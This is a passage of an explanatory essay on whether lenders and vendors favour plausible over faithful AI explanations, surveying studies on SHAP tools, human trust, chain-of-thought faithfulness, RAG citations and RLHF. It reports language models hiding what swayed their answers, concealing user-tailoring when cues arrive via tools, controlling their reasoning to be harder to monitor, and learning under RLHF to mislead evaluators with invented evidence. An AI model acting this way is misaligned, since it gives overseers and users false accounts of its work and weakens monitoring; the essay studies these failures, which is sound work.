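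An examiner might also be reassured if two explanation methods agree, but a company can influence that agreement too. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which came partly from the vendor Arthur, proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, and calls the amount of disagreement a "controllable model parameter". The proposal is open about its purpose and isn't meant to deceive, but if a vendor trains a model this way, agreement between two methods becomes weaker evidence that either is right.

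### Which is more likely in practice?

The tampering experiments used models that researchers had built from public or simulated data, so they show what companies could do, not what any company has done. The incentives suggest that companies choose explanations more often than they engineer them. If a company builds a model to fool explanation tools, an investigator could find the code and employees could report it. Trying three reference groups and keeping the one that produces the reasons it is most comfortable showing leaves only a technical decision that the company can defend.

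Even then, an outsider could rarely tell whether the choice was cynical, careless, or reasonable. The lender has to choose some method and reference group, and a convenient result doesn't prove that it chose them to get that result. The best evidence would be a record of the explanations a company generated but decided not to use.

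## Do people notice when an explanation is wrong?

A company gains little from a convenient but false explanation if readers can tell it is wrong. Vendors use demonstrations, user ratings and contract renewals to learn what customers want. If loan officers, managers and examiners can't tell true explanations from false ones, that feedback rewards plausible explanations even when they are false. In most experiments, people mostly failed to notice when explanations were wrong, though some did better when they knew the subject or could question the model.

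Some of these experiments use explanations that are empty or false. Others pair a faulty model with a genuine explanation and test whether people find the fault.

### Explanations with no content

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known experiment on empty reasons, run at a university photocopier in New York. A researcher approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to use the machine first. Some heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The favour counted as small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the researcher had more.

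| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason made no difference to the big favour, so the study doesn't prove that any reason will do, as popular accounts claim. The small-favour result depends on very few people, since 14 out of 15 agreed after hearing the empty reason and 9 out of 15 after hearing none. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) that the data are too noisy to support the popular claim. Folkes's partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), didn't reproduce the result. In one of its studies, people were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said they felt sick, so they had evidently listened to the reason.

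*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea with a diet app. Thirty people with IT backgrounds used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten got no explanations, ten got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten got fuller ones that mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the app was.

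Only two of the ten people who got no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with nine of those who got empty explanations and all ten who got full ones. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

The groups were tiny, and Eiband and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to other products, such as financial ones. The app was also a mock-up with preset recommendations and no algorithm. The ten people who got the "real" explanations therefore trusted an account of calculations that never took place, and they could not have discovered this from what was on the screen.

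A careful reader can recognise an explanation that gives no real reason, and someone who has been refused a loan has more cause to read carefully than someone deciding what to have for lunch. But careful reading helps much less when a false reason is specific and sounds sensible.

### A biased model that law students would deploy

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested misleading explanations. They built a model that uses race and gender to judge whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. They produced three surrogate explanations, each a short list of if-then rules that agreed with the model on 97% to 99% of defendants. Forty-one law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, each saw either the model's own rules or one of the surrogates, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

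| Rules the students saw | Race and gender included? | Past jail terms and missed court dates included? | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | Yes | No | 9% |
| Surrogate | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Surrogate | No | No | 70% |
| Surrogate | No | Yes | 88% |

The researchers first surveyed the students about which facts a bail model should and shouldn't use, then designed the most misleading surrogate to match their answers. A vendor could learn its customers' views on this through ordinary market research.

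Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between the top and bottom halves of the table is very large. Students rejected the model when they could see that it used race. Those who trusted it after seeing the misleading rules weren't being careless, because those rules left that information out.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that a surrogate can mislead even if it always agrees with the model. If an acceptable input is perfectly correlated with an unacceptable one, the surrogate can use the acceptable input to reproduce every decision that the model bases on the other.

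### Data scientists who explained away the faults

Specialists who choose or approve explanation tools might be better at noticing wrong explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use either SHAP or an inherently interpretable model, which adds up a separate curve for each input to make its prediction. The participants examined a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted common faults in the data.

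For one of the six issues, the researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the predictions jumped at 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed. One of the others remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

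Some participants trusted the tools because other people used them, as Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave scrambled explanations to about half of them, presenting the least important inputs as the most important and vice versa. The scrambling lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but not their confidence that the explanations were reasonable. It also did not significantly change how ready they thought the model was for use. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model as ready.

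So when an explanation looked odd, people tended to blame the model. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found something similar with an image classifier. Participants underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made less sense to a human, regardless of the accuracy they had observed.

This could put a faithful tool at a commercial disadvantage. If a lender's model relies on the age of the applicant's car, a tool that reports this makes the model look worse than a rival tool that reports "length of credit history". A manager who wants the model approved might prefer the rival tool.

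### Clinicians and a biased model

The largest of these experiments tested whether an explanation could help people notice a bad model. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Without AI help, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time.

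The clinicians then saw predictions from an AI model. Some came from a reasonably accurate version, and others from a version with a deliberate bias, such as predicting pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw a saliency map on the chest X-ray.

| Predictions shown | Change in clinicians' accuracy without maps | Change with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
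| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points. The uncertainty ranges from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the maps may not have helped.

Some of the maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in patients over 80. These maps gave a real clue to the model's fault, but the clinicians mostly failed to use it. The experiment provides little evidence about whether clinicians can spot a false map. But if they can't use a revealing one, a hospital has less reason to pay extra for faithfulness.

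Clinicians may like saliency maps even when the maps don't improve their diagnoses. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a saliency map as well, but the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. In a separate survey, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM maps highly for understandability and trust. The two studies differed in methods and participants, but a hospital that only asked its staff what they thought of the maps could easily get good reviews of a feature that didn't improve diagnoses.

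### The most helpful explanation came from another model

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured people's satisfaction and judgement in the same experiment. They gave 125 high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether each answer was right. A fifth saw only the answers, and the rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation.

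| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | – |
| The AI's own reasoning text | 75% | 54% | 57% |
| A summary of that text | 66% | 51% | 64% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 72% |

"Helpful" means that the explanation helped the participant understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument scored highest, although a different AI model wrote it afterwards and could not have known how the first one worked. The first model's own reasoning text scored lowest. That text may not be faithful either, but it did come from the model that gave the answer.

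The evidence on errors is weaker than Palod and colleagues suggest. They conclude that one-sided arguments and reasoning text increase "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But in their figures, that share was 44% with one-sided arguments and 42% with reasoning text, both lower than the 47% with no explanation. One-sided arguments did raise the acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 in 100, and giving both sides had a benefit of about 7 in 100, but both differences are small enough to be chance in groups of 25 people. The gap in helpfulness ratings is much larger.

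### Who noticed?

Experience helped in the survey by Kaur and colleagues. Data scientists who had worked with machine learning for longer, or who read the charts more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model. Participants also read the inherently interpretable model's charts more accurately than SHAP's. Every participant had a short tutorial, but only about 6% could accurately say what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant.

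*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) measured trust in AI using simulated loan approvals. Average trust rose from 2.98 without explanations to 4.22 with interactive ones. The mere presence of an explanation swayed novices most, while experts adjusted their trust according to whether the AI was good or bad.

People also judge an AI's answers more accurately when they already know the solution. Among participants who saw the one-sided argument in Palod and colleagues' study, those who said they already knew the solution judged 77% of the AI's answers correctly, compared with 51% for those who couldn't solve the problem.

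This kind of knowledge lets people catch a wrong answer, and sometimes an absurd reason, but it may not help them notice that a sensible reason is false. The law students knew that a bail model shouldn't use race, and the misleading rules worked because they fit that expectation. Similarly, an experienced loan officer who reads "Limited credit experience" in a refusal letter may find the reason sensible without being able to tell whether it is the real one.

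Letting people question the model seems more promising. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore the bail model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six then trusted it, much closer to the 9% who trusted it after seeing its real rules. Six people is a very small sample, but the result makes sense because these students could find out the fact that the misleading rules left out. Interactive features that don't reveal such facts might only make a product more appealing, since interactive explanations produced the most trust in the loan study.

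People also sometimes resist plausible but unfaithful explanations without any help. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested what they call "bogus explanations" on people guessing whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants tended to rely on their own intuition, and those who saw bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw none. But most people have opinions about pop songs, while a refused loan applicant has no comparable intuition about what a lender's model did.

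### From the laboratory to the purchasing department

Suppose a lender tests two explanation tools by asking its staff which one better helps them understand the model. One tool gives arguments only for the model's answer, while the other gives arguments for and against it. If the staff respond like Palod and colleagues' participants, 83% will approve of the first tool and 72% of the second, so the lender will choose the first even if the second leads to fewer mistakes. A vendor that sees the same ratings will also develop its product toward one-sided explanations.

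Comparing products side by side, as buyers often do, might protect the lender against crude falsehoods, but a refused applicant sees only one letter. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) showed 99 people headlines that a language model had suggested, some with deliberately false accounts of its reasoning. People trusted all the responses about equally when they rated them one at a time, but they put the false accounts lower when they ranked the responses against each other.

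People who judge explanations just by reading them can't rank a false one lower unless it sounds worse, and it may sound better. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) bases the finding in its title on an experiment with news headlines and trivia.

Satisfied users may also check less, so a popular tool could go unexamined for longer. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations and less on the underlying evidence. The correlations were modest, and they could also arise because people who check the evidence find reasons to distrust the AI.

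Unlike these participants, professional buyers have weeks rather than minutes and can hire specialists. They can also run the model on altered inputs, which almost none of the participants could do. Lakkaraju and Bastani's question about deployment comes closest to a purchase, but participants didn't have to spend money or take responsibility for the model afterwards. The experiments therefore support the conclusion that a company will probably favour plausibility if it chooses an explanation tool by reading its output or by asking users whether they like it. The experiments don't show how many companies choose that way.

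## Are the reasons given by language models any more reliable?

Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, which is easier to read than a list of SHAP values but not necessarily more faithful. In tests, the stated reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer. How often this happens depends on the model, the source of the influence and who judges the reasoning.

### Four kinds of explanation

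Suppose a lender uses a language model to read an applicant's documents and recommend whether to lend to her. The model can include reasons in its answer. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer, and the lender may see all of it or only a summary. If the model uses the lender's policy documents, it can cite them. The lender might instead keep its ordinary credit model and use a language model only to turn that model's SHAP values into sentences for staff or customers.

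| What the reader gets | What a faithful version would have to match |
|---|---|
| Reasons stated in the answer | Whatever in the documents changed the recommendation |
| Reasoning, or a summary of it | The same, and a summary must also match the full reasoning |
| Citations | The documents the answer depended on, which must also support it |
| Prose based on SHAP values | The SHAP values, which must themselves match the credit model |

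A language model writes its reasons as it writes any other text, by predicting what should come next, so it can produce a convincing reason that has little to do with its answer. Summaries of reasoning and prose descriptions of SHAP values can also be wrong, either because the source is unfaithful or because the text misreports it. An accurate summary of unfaithful reasoning is still unfaithful, and so is an accurate description of SHAP values that misstate what the credit model did.

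### Hints that change the answer

Researchers usually test stated reasoning with a hint experiment. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C. Then they ask again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they assume the cue changed its answer, and they check whether the reasoning acknowledges the professor's opinion. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue.

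This reverses the usual perturbation test. Researchers change the input first and then check whether the explanation mentions the change, so they can detect omissions, like the postcode missing from the earlier refusal letter.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who swayed models with cues such as an answer from a supposed expert and found that the models' explanations didn't mention the cues. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the method to two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

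Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint. A second language model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 70% of about 10,000 switched answers. Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers for words related to the hint, which is a cruder measure.

| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint, according to the judge | Reasoning contains hint-related words | Final answer contains hint-related words |
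|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 93% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 96% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% | 80% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 60% | 30% |

The two models with the most faithful reasoning almost never mentioned the hint in their final answers. A customer who sees only the answer would learn less from them than from Seed-1.6-Flash, which had the least faithful reasoning of the 12 models.

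A low faithfulness rate also matters less if hints rarely change the answer. Hints changed Qwen3.5-27B's answers about 45% of the time and Seed-1.6-Flash's about 22%. Multiplying each figure by the share of switches that the model's reasoning didn't acknowledge shows that both models made unacknowledged switches roughly 14% of the time. A buyer who compared only their faithfulness rates would have thought Qwen much safer.

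The choice of judge can change the results as much as the choice of model. When Young used a word search backed by a panel of three other models as the judge, the average rate rose from 70% to 83%, and Qwen3.5-27B went from seventh place to first, with 99%. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 75% is almost twice what Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a more generous judge could all have contributed to the difference.

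### Models released in 2026

A more recent test, described in *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on* ("cot" is short for chain of thought), covers 30 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6. A human researcher designed the experiments and wrote them up, and an automated research system at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran them. Anthropic had written in its reports on new models that such tests no longer worked, because recent models hardly used the hints. In the new test, every model still followed some incorrect hints, although the newer Claude models did so less than the older ones. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed incorrect hints most often, and they rarely acknowledged it.

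All 30 models acknowledged a hint less often when it pointed to the right answer than to a wrong one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arose because models sometimes solve a question on a second attempt without help. Excluding the questions where this happened reduced the gap to 19 points. The remaining gap is a problem for buyers because they have little reason to examine the reasoning behind an answer that turns out to be correct.

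The same project couldn't reproduce the low rate for DeepSeek-R1 with a recent judge, Claude Opus 4.8, but came close to the published figure with an older one, Claude 3 Opus. Some of the apparent progress since 2025 may therefore come from newer judges applying a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement.

In business software, a model is more likely to be influenced by a file than by a remark about a professor. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of influence on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave each model a question, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's political views. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's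 message or in the output of a software tool the model had supposedly called.

They then checked how often the models' reasoning recorded a decision to tailor an answer that matched the user's views. All 15 models recorded this less often when the evidence came through the tool than when it came in the message, and less often when they had to infer the views from raw material. The gap between the message and the tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it. If these results carry over to lending, a model that picks up an irrelevant detail from an applicant's bank statements would be less likely to mention it than if a loan officer had typed it into the request.

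Passing a hint experiment doesn't prove that a model's reasoning is faithful in general, because researchers can check only for the cues they planted. Reasoning can also mislead without omitting anything. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on the inner workings of models, which found that some settle on an answer early but keep writing as if still working it out. Such reasoning is closer to a post-hoc explanation than to a record of how the model reached its answer.

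### What customers are shown

Customers of the leading model companies usually can't read the full reasoning. In the 30-model test, recent Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models provided only a summary. Their rates are based on those summaries, so they aren't directly comparable with the other models' rates.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep a model's full reasoning private, since competitors could use it to train their own models. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it listed competitive advantage and user experience among its reasons for hiding the raw text. It also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which works best if the company doesn't train the reasoning to please users.

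The last reason is somewhat persuasive. If customers could see the full reasoning and rate it, a company would be tempted to train its models to write reasoning that customers like, which could make it more plausible and less faithful. But hiding the reasoning makes it harder for a lender to test the explanations. If a summary leaves out an applicant's postcode, the lender can't tell whether the full reasoning left it out too. The lender can still change the postcode and run the model again, which is the more reliable test.

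Business customers can find some warnings in the technical documents. The paper on the 30-model test quotes an earlier Anthropic report: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its sister model Mythos 5.1 states that the model is among the best the company has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This ability doesn't show that the model misuses it, but a lender that has read the card would have little excuse for treating the summary as proof of why the model recommended a refusal.

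### Citations to documents the model didn't use

Citations seem easier to trust because the reader can open the document. However, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) points out that a citation can be correct without being faithful. It is correct if the document supports the statement, but faithful only if the model also relied on the document to produce the statement. A model may know from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answer from memory, and then cite a document that agrees. The paper calls this post-rationalization. Some systems write the whole answer before looking for supporting documents, so their citations are unfaithful by design.

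Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained specifically to base its answers on documents. They gave it a question with five passages and took a short phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin". They then added the phrase to another passage and asked again. The phrase alone gives no information about the question, so a model that cites the altered passage is probably just matching words.

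| Where they added the phrase | How often the model cited that passage |
|---|---|
| A relevant passage it hadn't cited before | 57% |
| A passage it had cited for something else | 55% |
| An unrelated passage | 12% |

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeats the test with much smaller models and adds a comparison with no planted phrase. The comparison casts doubt on the middle row, because a passage that the model already cites for one statement will appear among its citations anyway. In the paper's version of that test, the passage appeared every time without a planted phrase.

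The test in the top row still showed an effect after the comparison, though at lower rates. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the model moved 9% to 15% of its citations to the altered passage. On a fourth set, based on other web pages, it moved 3%. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still available.

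Khan and Bhuyan describe this as about one unfaithful citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions, but they measured how often a citation moves after someone tampers with the documents, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. A citation that doesn't move may still be post-rationalized, and a model that cites the altered passage may have taken the added words as genuine evidence. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) traced which internal parts of a small Llama model control its citations and found that it relies heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same name appears in both places. This offers some support for the view that models post-rationalize their citations.

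None of these studies tested a finished search engine or legal research product, so a law firm can't learn from them how its own software behaves. Unfaithful citations may also do less damage in legal research than false reasons do in a refusal letter, because a lawyer can read the cited case and see whether it supports the statement, while a refused applicant has no source to check. The greater danger is that the model answers from memory and cites the one case that agrees, while leaving out two that don't. The citation would be correct, but the lawyer would still get a misleading picture of the law.

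### SHAP values in prose

Some financial companies now use language models to explain their other models. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 people who had worked with AI in finance, most of them in Europe. One presented SHAP charts to a business team that couldn't understand them, then translated the charts into words by hand. Another used language models to make Shapley values "more humanly understandable". A third stressed that someone has to keep checking the results manually.

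In the earlier worked example, the calculation attributed 8 points of the applicant's extra risk to heavy card use and 4 to her short credit history. A language model might misreport this by writing that the lender refused her mainly because her short history made it hard to judge how she handles debt. That explanation puts the factors in the wrong order and adds a motive that isn't in the numbers. It is also more persuasive than the numbers because it reads as a coherent story.

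This kind of prose is in one respect the easiest of the four explanations to check, because the lender has the SHAP values it should match. A simple program can confirm that the text names the right factors in the right order and doesn't present a strength as a weakness. Invented motives are harder to detect automatically, though a lender could avoid them by using fixed sentences. Neither precaution helps if the SHAP values came from a poorly chosen reference group, and polished prose may make staff less likely to question that choice.

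The interviews give mixed evidence about what buyers want. Interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as basic requirements, and one called an inaccurate explanation a "double issue" because it adds a second error to any made by the model. But they mostly meant the accuracy of the AI system itself, and they said that ease of understanding decides whether people adopt a tool. One said nobody will use it "if I cannot communicate what I'm doing." A company with these priorities would immediately notice explanations that were hard to read but might miss ones that were wrong.

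### Training on approval

The way companies train language models can favour plausibility before any customer sees the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the company trains the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters can't tell a sound argument from one that only seems sound, training rewards both.

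*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in two tasks. In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to decide which answer was right, and earned more for correct decisions. The researchers trained one version of the model on ratings of arguments like these and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. In the second task, a model wrote short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked.

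| Training | Outputs that people approved | Errors in people's judgements | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6 points | 43% → 59% | +24 points |
| Questions, general preferences | +9 points | 41% → 48% | +24 points |
| Programming | +14 points | 31% → 46% | +18 points |

The outputs were barely more correct than before. After training, the model defended its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Nobody had asked for these changes, but persuasive outputs earned higher rewards, so the model produced more of them. A vendor that follows user ratings would similarly move towards the one-sided arguments that Palod and colleagues' participants found most helpful.

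The study is limited evidence about current products. The models were small and are now old, the evaluators had little time, and on programming tasks the models were rewarded for passing two very simple tests, which stood in for human approval. The study also measured whether people accepted wrong answers, not whether the model's arguments reflected how it had chosen those answers. But an argument with invented evidence can hardly be a faithful account of what the model found in the passage.

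Rewarding models for correct answers instead of approval doesn't seem to solve the problem. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found such training made reasoning only modestly more faithful before the gains levelled off. When training taught models to exploit a flaw in how researchers scored their answers, their reasoning included this exploit less than 2% of the time. Khan and Bhuyan compared a base model with three search models that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. Two cited documents about as faithfully as the base model, and the third did slightly worse.

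Rewarding faithfulness directly looks more promising. *CRoS* (2026) reports that a reward designed for faithfulness leads to both higher accuracy and more faithful reasoning. Its hint experiment is stricter than most because it uses only questions that the model first answered correctly, and leaves them open-ended so that the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by luck. A company can therefore train for faithful reasoning, but it has to do so deliberately, because rewarding approval or accuracy doesn't seem to produce it.

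### Could a language model explain a credit refusal?

In *Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements*, a position paper for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) cover six sets of financial rules in the United States, Europe and Asia. They contend that exact SHAP values are impossible to compute for language models, that LIME gives unstable results, and that the models' stated reasoning is unfaithful. In one set of experiments they cite, only 1 of 426 biased outputs came with an explanation that acknowledged the bias. They call the present situation "regulatory compliance theater" and want either a fundamental advance in understanding these models or limits on how financial companies use them.

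A lender could calculate exact SHAP values for a language model by treating each topic in an application, rather than each word, as an input. Topics are enough because a refusal letter gives reasons such as income or late payments. With ten topics, the calculation needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, runs of the model. The objection to SHAP assumes that each word, or piece of a word, is a separate input, so an application of 500 pieces would need 2⁵⁰⁰ runs, which no computer could perform. Using topics would give coarse results, and an application with whole topics missing might confuse the model, but these are familiar problems in testing any credit model.

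The figures on stated reasoning are also less decisive than they look. Young measured acknowledgement rates of 40% to 90%, far above 1 in 426, though the experiments differ too much for an exact comparison. Even at 90%, a lender that copied the model's stated reasons into its letters would omit a real influence in many cases. US law requires a letter to include every principal reason, so on this point Guo, Wu and Yiu are right in practice, even if "cannot" is too strong.

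The most serious objection is probably that a lender doesn't have to let the language model decide. It could use the model only to extract facts from documents, such as an applicant's income and number of late payments, and pass these to a scorecard that makes the decision. The reasons would then come from the scorecard, which anyone can read. Guo, Wu and Yiu list hybrid designs of this kind among the counterarguments they consider. The design's one weak point is that the language model might misread a payslip, and the scorecard would then give an accurate reason based on a false income. But the applicant knows what she earns, so she could check a letter that cites low income.

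## What makes buyers insist on faithful explanations?

Large US banks are the best example of buyers who check explanations. According to FinRegLab's framework, lenders have increasingly switched from surrogate models to Shapley methods, such as SHAP, to produce the reasons in their refusal letters. Reasons from a surrogate model sound as plausible as reasons from SHAP, so a lender that cared only about plausibility would have had little reason to switch, although some may have just followed other lenders.

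Banks also choose an explanation method to suit the model. They often use a version of SHAP designed for decision trees with XGBoost, because research suggests it is more accurate than the faster default. They tend to use Integrated Gradients for neural networks, and some lenders have begun using Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that treats related inputs as a group.

Banks could also run FinRegLab's perturbation test before launch and repeat it afterwards. In the earlier example of the applicant with late card payments, the tester replaces all the late-payment inputs at once with those of a strong applicant who has no late payments. The predicted risk falls, late payments disappear from the letter, and heavy card use becomes the leading reason. The tester repeats this with other strong applicants to get an average and a confidence interval. The tester can also change the inputs behind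 reasons not listed in the letter, to see whether any of them would have improved the score more.

### Why these banks check

The banks in the working group answered to examiners, had built their own models, and employed specialist staff. Under the regulators' older guidance on model risk, they also separated model developers from validators. An independent validator's job is to look for faults in last year's letters that a developer may prefer not to find.

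Banks have their own use for accurate refusal reasons. A sudden change in the mix of reasons can be a sign that a bank's applicants have changed or that its model is behaving differently, and an unfaithful tool might hide that change. Banks also want clear letters because they reduce complaints, but a clear, false letter may do that just as well.

The framework can't show which of these influences matters most, because the four participating banks had all of them. Smaller banks also answer to examiners but often lack the staff. Nonbank lenders may have the staff but face less supervision, and FinRegLab notes that they may be more likely to use models with thousands of inputs. Supervision probably gives a lender a reason to test, while staff and access to the model make testing possible.

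The next few years should provide better evidence of whether banks tested mainly to satisfy examiners or for their own benefit. Regulators have relaxed or withdrawn much of the guidance behind these practices since banks developed them, so testing should decline if examiners were the main reason for it and change little otherwise.

This account of good practice comes from the banks themselves, and the framework is partly meant to show regulators and others that they use machine learning responsibly. A bank can participate without following every practice described. Some lenders still choose methods for convenience, such as comparing each applicant with the highest score the model allows so that they don't have to update the comparison when the approval cutoff changes. An applicant needs to know where she fell short of approval, but this comparison shows where she fell short of a perfect score.

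### Can smaller lenders do the same?

The price of the tool shouldn't stop a smaller lender, since free SHAP software did about as well as the commercial products in the 2023 tests. The lender will have more trouble running a vendor's model on altered applicant data and finding someone who can interpret the results.

Several small banks could share that person through the joint checks that regulators allow. If twenty banks split the hypothetical $50,000 test cost from earlier, each would pay $2,500. The shared result would be most useful if the banks all used the same version of the model and similar reference groups. Otherwise, each bank would still need to run part of the test itself.

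A small bank may also have to decide which model its letters should explain. Some banks use a second, newer model only to reconsider applicants whom their main model has refused. FinRegLab reports that many lenders take the reasons from the main model, since it made the refusal, while others take them from the second model, since it could have reversed the refusal and didn't. If the bank tests a model other than the one its letters explain, it won't learn anything about the letters.

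### Models that need no separate explanation

A lender could avoid much of this testing by buying an interpretable model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should design inherently interpretable models because explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could seriously harm society.

*The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) illustrates the benefit of an interpretable rule with an invented law school. The school divides an applicant's admission test score by 100, divides her grade average by 2, and admits her if the sum exceeds 3.5. An applicant with a test score of 175 and an average of 3.8 gets 1.75 + 1.9 = 3.65 and is admitted. A rejected applicant can work out exactly how much she needs to improve. The rule itself is the explanation, so there is no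 separate explanation that could be unfaithful.

The main objection to interpretable models is that they may predict less accurately. A developer who considers only interpretable models chooses from a smaller set, and the best model in that set can't be more accurate than the best model overall. This is true, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the developer loses, and the loss could be zero.

As Babic and Cohen recount, Rudin argues that interpretable models often lose no significant accuracy when the data consist of meaningful inputs, such as income or late payments. A model with only three rules was as accurate as COMPAS, a well-known commercial product for predicting reoffending, on data from Broward County, Florida. This evidence is a little weaker than it sounds, because COMPAS may not be the best possible model. Rudin also argues that when many different models predict about equally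 well, at least one of them is probably interpretable.

In the 2023 study of credit tools, the complex models predicted better than the simple ones, but they also had far more inputs, so some of the gap may come from the extra data. The study therefore doesn't show how well a carefully built interpretable model would have done with the same information.

A buyer can find out whether a more complex model predicts better on its own data by having someone build both a simple and a complex one. FinRegLab reports that some banks require a simpler model as a benchmark, and that developers generally propose a more complex one only if it predicts better. This seems to be unusual elsewhere. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning don't try to create an interpretable model. It gives the example of Google, which replaced the US government's air quality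 index with an outside company's black-box model during the 2018 California wildfires.

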